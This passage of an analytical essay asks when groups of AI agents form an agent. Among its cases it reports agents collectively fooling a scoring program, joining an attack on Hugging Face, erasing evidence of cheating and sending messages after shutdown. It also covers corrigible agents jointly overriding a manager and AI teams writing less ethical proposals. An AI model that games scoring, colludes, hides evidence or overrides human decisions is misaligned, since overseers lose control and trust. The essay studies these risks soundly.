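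Hendrycks suggests trying to reduce the competition itself, through cooperation between companies and between countries. He would also avoid giving AIs legal rights for several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to influence which AIs spread. His third proposal is an "AI Leviathan", a group of AIs and people that would band together against any AI that tried to seize power, similar to Boudry's idea of using domesticated AIs to hunt feral ones. Hendrycks warns that the group's members might collude against people instead, which is a serious concern given that hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

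## Whether a group of agents can be an agent itself

Hendrycks's AI Leviathan would be a group that people had given a job. The Cooperative AI Foundation, in its 2025 report on multi-agent risks, is more worried about groups that develop dangerous capabilities or goals "that cannot be ascribed to any individual". It calls its discussion quite speculative, and at the time it knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

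### New capabilities and new goals

As an example of a new capability, the foundation imagines three AI systems, one that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that synthesises chemicals. None could design a dangerous compound alone, but together they might. The group's goal would still be whatever its users asked for.

The foundation illustrates a new goal with moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only tries to increase engagement or filter out unwelcome posts, but together they might steadily shift users' political views. This example is weaker than the first because the shift could be a side effect rather than a goal of the group.

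A definition of agency isn't helpful if every group meets it. In the formal model of *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), a collection of agents viewed as a whole is "just a *bigger* agent". This is convenient for proving theorems, but it would make three strangers who share a printer an agent. Philosophers, computer scientists and biologists have proposed narrower tests.

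### Prediction and intervention

In 1971 the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps to predict it. Someone playing against a chess program will predict its moves much better by assuming that it wants to win than by tracing its electronics. The assumption helps only if it improves on the predictions one could make without it. Dennett later pointed out that one can predict a lectern perfectly by supposing it wants to stay where it is, but this adds nothing to knowing that lecterns don't move.

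To judge whether a group is an agent, we can compare how well attributing goals to the group predicts its behaviour with what we could predict from its members. The Cooperative AI Foundation adopts Dennett's rule and uses termites as an example. Attributing the goal of building a mound to a colony may predict its behaviour very well, although it would be unreasonable to attribute that goal to a single termite.

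In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues define agents causally, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will keep switching it on when the room gets cold, so the thermostat alone does not count as an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as one.

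The same test applies to the moderation bots. If their choices began to push users' views in the opposite direction and the bots carried on as before, the original shift was only a side effect. If they changed their methods and restored the original shift, the group would look much more like an agent. The experimenter would also have to check that the bots weren't each responding separately, since otherwise the test would show only that the individual bots are agents.

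### Three judges and one verdict

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit ask whether a group forms attitudes that are not a simple sum of its members' attitudes. Their best-known example is a court of three judges, where the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Contract broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
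| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority opinions contradict each other. The court could vote on the first two questions and derive the verdict from the answers. It would then find the defendant liable, although two of its three judges disagree. Or it could vote on the verdict alone and find the defendant not liable, but then it would reject a conclusion that follows from the majority's answers to the first two questions.

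List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem is general. If a voting procedure accepts every consistent set of opinions, treats all members equally and handles every question in the same way, it will sometimes produce incomplete or inconsistent judgments on connected questions like these. To stay consistent, a group must therefore give up one of those conditions, and it may end up with a view that most of its members reject.

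This makes a group's attitudes partly independent of its members', but that alone isn't enough to make the group an agent. A short script could collect three language models' votes on the first two questions and print the verdict, and few people would call the script and the models an agent. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit also require a group to have aims and to act on them in light of its beliefs.

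### Groups that reproduce

Biologists have a different reason to ask when a group is a unit, because selection can act on any groups that meet Lewontin's three principles. The philosopher Samir Okasha points out that a group's fitness can mean either how many offspring its members leave or how many offspring groups it leaves.

Suppose one team has eight agents that share information and two that hoard it, while another has two sharers and eight hoarders. Sharing helps the whole team, but a sharer leaves fewer copies of itself than a hoarder on the same team. In the first team, each sharer leaves 2 copies on average and each hoarder 2.5. In the second, each sharer leaves 0.5 and each hoarder 1. Sharers fall from 80% to 76% of the first team and from 20% to 11% of the second. Yet they rise from 50% to 57% overall, because the first team leaves 21 copies and the second only 9.

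Team membership affects selection here, but only in the first of Okasha's senses, because the teams don't produce offspring teams. EvoMAS comes closer to the second sense because it copied and revised whole teams, including their lines of communication.

Peter Godfrey-Smith adds that groups can reproduce to different degrees. He judges the degree by whether each new group starts from a narrow bottleneck, such as a single cell, whether some members specialise in reproduction, and how much the members depend on each other. A human body scores high on all three, and a herd of buffalo scores low.

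This test identifies what selection can act on, which isn't quite the same as agency. A company can pursue goals without having offspring, and an oak tree reproduces while doing little that we'd call pursuing a goal. But the test helps explain where a group's goal could come from if nobody supplied one. Okasha argues that treating an organism as an agent makes sense only if its traits work towards a common end, and selection among whole groups could produce that kind of unity.

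The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg propose that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", as two microbes did when they merged into the first complex cell (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, 2025). Humans would provide reproduction and energy, and AI would handle information. Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this in AI's influence on whom people meet and hire, in how people and AI systems shape each other, and in people's growing dependence on AI for memory and decisions.

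These signs show dependence more than shared reproduction. The descendants of one of those microbes now live inside the cell and pass to its offspring, so the two succeed or fail together. But a child doesn't inherit its parents' AI model, and people can switch to another provider within minutes. Selection could act on humans and AI as a unit only if some human-AI combinations left more successors than others and those successors inherited the combination. Rainey and Hochberg present the idea as speculative and expect the outcome to depend more on how societies govern AI than on the technology.

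### Synergy in a guessing game

Researchers have begun to measure some properties that a group agent would probably need. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looks for synergy, which is information that several parts provide together but not separately. For example, suppose a lamp lights when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help you predict whether the lamp is lit, but knowing both lets you predict it with certainty.

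Riedl had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a game in which each picks a whole number and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many players there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they do better if some adjust more than others.

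Each of the three conditions had 200 groups. Agents in the first had only the rules. Those in the second also had personas, with a name, an occupation and personality traits. Those in the third had all of this and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

One of Riedl's measures takes the group's error in one round and asks how much it reveals about the error in the next. It then subtracts what each agent's own guess reveals about that next error:

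*S* = *I*(error now; next error) − sum of *I*(each agent's guess now; next error).

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive *S* means the group's total predicts its own future better than the summed contributions of the separate guesses do.

Small samples can make such scores positive by chance, so Riedl compared them with scores from scrambled data. One method mixed up which agent had made which guess. Another kept each agent's sequence of guesses but shifted the sequences in time so they no longer lined up.

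By this measure, only about 3.5% of the groups individually passed the usual 5% significance threshold, no more than chance would produce. The evidence for synergy is that pooling the groups gave a highly significant result in every condition, and that typical scores in a second analysis were above zero after correction for bias. So the effect may be real, but the test can't reliably show whether a particular group has it.

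The instruction to think about others had a clearer effect. The guesses of three agents together carried significant information about the group's next error only in that condition, but they predicted it no better than the guesses of the most informative two. Riedl attributes this to the agents all responding to the same feedback, rather than forming more complicated relationships with each other. The agents also differed more consistently from one another in this condition, though some of those differences came from the personas.

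Groups' success rates did not differ significantly between conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy (the information that agents have in common) predicted success on its own, but groups did better when they had both. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites this result as evidence that coordination requires a balance between a shared aim and different contributions.

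The study is a useful way to check whether a group is more than the sum of its parts, but it doesn't detect goals, since the lamp and its two switches have perfect synergy and no goals. Riedl also warns against taking the results as evidence of sophisticated cognition, and chose the target that all the agents were trying to reach.

### Obedient agents that override people together

One safety property is corrigibility, which means that an agent lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that two agents can each be corrigible alone and still override a person when they act together.

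In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign. An agent can launch its campaign without permission, ask the marketing manager, or scrap it. The manager knows how profitable each campaign would be but sometimes makes mistakes. When asked about a single campaign that would earn 1 unit, the manager approves it about 73% of the time. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, and the profit is 40% of what the first would earn alone plus 60% of what the second would earn alone.

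Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 on average and the other's to lose 0.48, but is very uncertain about both. The table gives the profit agent 1 expects, then the profit agent 2 expects.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

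If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 prefers to ask, because it then expects 0.49 instead of 0.48. The same is true of agent 2 if agent 1 scraps. But if both ask, agent 1 can do better by launching, because it then expects 0.41 instead of 0.39. Asking would let the manager run only agent 2's campaign, which agent 1 thinks is bad. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 prefers to launch too. Both launching is the only Nash equilibrium in which neither agent picks its action at random.

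Corrigibility carries over to the group when the profit from both campaigns is the sum of their separate profits, because each agent's choice then adds the same amount whatever the other does. Agrawal and colleagues show that corrigibility can fail to carry over when the combined profit differs slightly from that sum. They assume that agents choose simultaneously and can't communicate, so agents that could agree to ask might avoid the problem.

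The example shows how a group can go wrong, but it's hardly evidence of a group agent. Both agents expect a worse result than if both had asked. A single agent that controlled both campaigns and had agent 1's beliefs would scrap campaign 2 and ask about campaign 1, for an expected profit of 0.49. One with agent 2's beliefs would do the reverse. Neither would override the manager, so the worse result comes from the two agents not acting as a single agent.

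### Organisations that lose sight of ethics

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found a similar failure in experiments. They compared single models with teams whose members ran on the same model and had assigned roles. In ten tasks based on US federal agencies' actions against companies, a simulated consultancy advised clients on problems such as increasing a bank's profits. In two more tasks, teams wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

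With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single models on business goals but worse on ethics, which in the consultancy tasks meant following Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Single models refused more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the difference. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single models' proposals.

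Two possible reasons appear in the transcripts. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, often ignored ethical questions that a single model had to consider because it was handling the whole problem. And when some agents did raise concerns by email, others ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to those agents. In the software teams, one agent approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, despite having developed a more balanced method itself.

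A newer model, Opus 4.5, closed most of the gap in two of the three settings. The table shows how much lower teams scored than single models on ethics, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the news task, the newer model made single agents and teams more ethical by the same amount, so the gap between them didn't change. Shen and colleagues found a similarly large gap with Sonnet 4 but not with two GPT models. Working in a group therefore doesn't make every model behave worse.

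The consultancy comes fairly close to passing List and Pettit's test. Its final proposal depended on who was still receiving emails, so it could ignore objections that several members had raised. But the group hadn't acquired a new goal. It was still producing the profitable proposals the researchers had asked for, but had lost a constraint on how to produce them.

### The simulated market

The population of arithmetic agents is a good case for the tests because its members had no information about what was being selected. The population in the token market can look as if it wanted to save money.

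That description predicts the direction in which the prompts changed, but the rules for bankruptcy and copying predict more, and they also explain why one founder's descendants usually took over. An agent that wanted to save tokens and knew how would have given very short answers from the start, but the population was still losing money after 25 rounds. Dennett's rule therefore gives only weak support for treating the population as an agent.

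In Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, a population passes the causal test only together with the process that shapes it, as with the thermostat. The markets had different payment rules, so the agents' answers led to different results, and the populations adapted in opposite directions. But if the program had stopped replacing bankrupt agents, the surviving prompts would have stayed the same. By the causal test, any population that evolves in response to its environment would be an agent, including Tierra's parasites, so the test seems too broad here.

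The other two tests are easier to apply. The agents never exchanged opinions, so the population had no process for forming a view that could differ from theirs. Only individual prompts had offspring. To select populations, the researchers would have had to run many markets side by side and copy whole populations from the most successful ones.

### The July agents

The OpenAI agents come closer because they communicated, divided up work and sometimes gave up their own chances for the group. The group also had capabilities that no single member had. According to Wijk and colleagues, some agents set up automatic messages to be sent to the board after those agents had submitted their answers and stopped running. The board could therefore receive information about the end of a run that the agent itself would never see.

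Most members of the board wanted to fool the scoring program for their own sakes, which predicts much of what happened, including the rush to Hugging Face when an attack on it became possible. Supposing that the board itself wanted to fool the program predicts the same things, but the members' own motives also predict some of the differences between them. Agents that had already seen an answer obtained by cheating wanted to erase the evidence from their records, while agents that hadn't cared less about this. The chief coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems would let it replace the impossible tasks with easier ones, and seems to have lost interest when others found no connection.

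Nobody has run the causal test on the group, but two events give some idea of how it might have responded. The research continued after the board's founder handed it over, so the project didn't depend on one agent. Then, early on 12 July, many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Activity fell sharply and the attack wound down. A group with a strong goal of its own might have found new coordinators, but the attack had produced little that helped with scoring, so even a determined group might have abandoned it.

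The board had no regular procedure for turning members' opinions into a common view. A veto could let one agent outweigh many, but the result still depended directly on what members thought of that proposal. The false belief about the scoring check was also just one that most members held. Some teams followed precedents and rules about ownership, which is closer to what List and Pettit have in mind, though agents often broke those rules.

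The group fails the evolutionary test, because it left no offspring groups.

### Similar agents or one agent

A sceptic can say that the July agents looked like one agent only because they were so alike. Nearly all ran on the same model, and many faced the same obstacle. The philosopher John Searle gives the example of people in a park who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Their movements could look coordinated even though each person only wants to stay dry.

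Copying can also make a group look like an agent. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated how opinions spread and found that conformity can push populations of individually aligned agents into stable misaligned states. Such a state may look like a goal, but it could persist just because each agent keeps following the others.

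Anderson mentions two explanations for the July incident, which he describes as overlapping. Interacting with the group may have made each agent more misaligned, or the group may itself have been an agent that was less aligned than its members.

The sceptic's reply explains the shared aim well, but it less easily explains why some agents damaged their own chances in order to run an experiment for others. A general habit of helping or obeying other agents could account for this, and OpenAI's training may have produced one. But employees' habits and beliefs could likewise explain everything a company does. List and Pettit accept that a group's attitudes depend entirely on its members, and still consider some companies agents because of how those members are organised. So explaining a group's behaviour through its members doesn't rule out a group agent. The question is whether the group's aim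 would survive changes that should end it if it were only the sum of its members' aims.

Researchers could test this with groups in a sealed environment.

| Change | If members only share an aim | If the group has its own goal |
|---|---|---|
| Tell all members that they have passed their tasks | Most of them stop | The work continues |
| Gradually replace them with agents that have other tasks | The aim changes with the members | Newcomers take up the old aim |
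| Remove all the agents doing one job | Others do it only if it helps with their own tasks | Others take over even at a cost to their own tasks |
| Pay members to act against the group's aim | The group abandons the aim | The group finds ways to keep members working towards it |

Even if newcomers took up the old aim, they might just be obeying any message they find. Researchers could check for this by running the same agents alone with a copy of the board's messages, and by planting messages that promote a different aim. If newcomers followed whichever message they read last, the group wouldn't have much of a goal. The case for a group agent would be much stronger if the group corrected them and returned to its original work.

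The answer would affect what developers should do. If the July agents only shared an aim, fixing the impossible tasks or retraining the model should prevent most of the trouble. If a group can keep a goal while its members change, developers would also have to cut its communication channels and remove the records that newcomers learn from. But similar agents can be dangerous without forming a group agent. Anderson warns that something in a shared environment could make many copies of a model misbehave at once, and recommends monitoring them with a different model, ideally from a different family.
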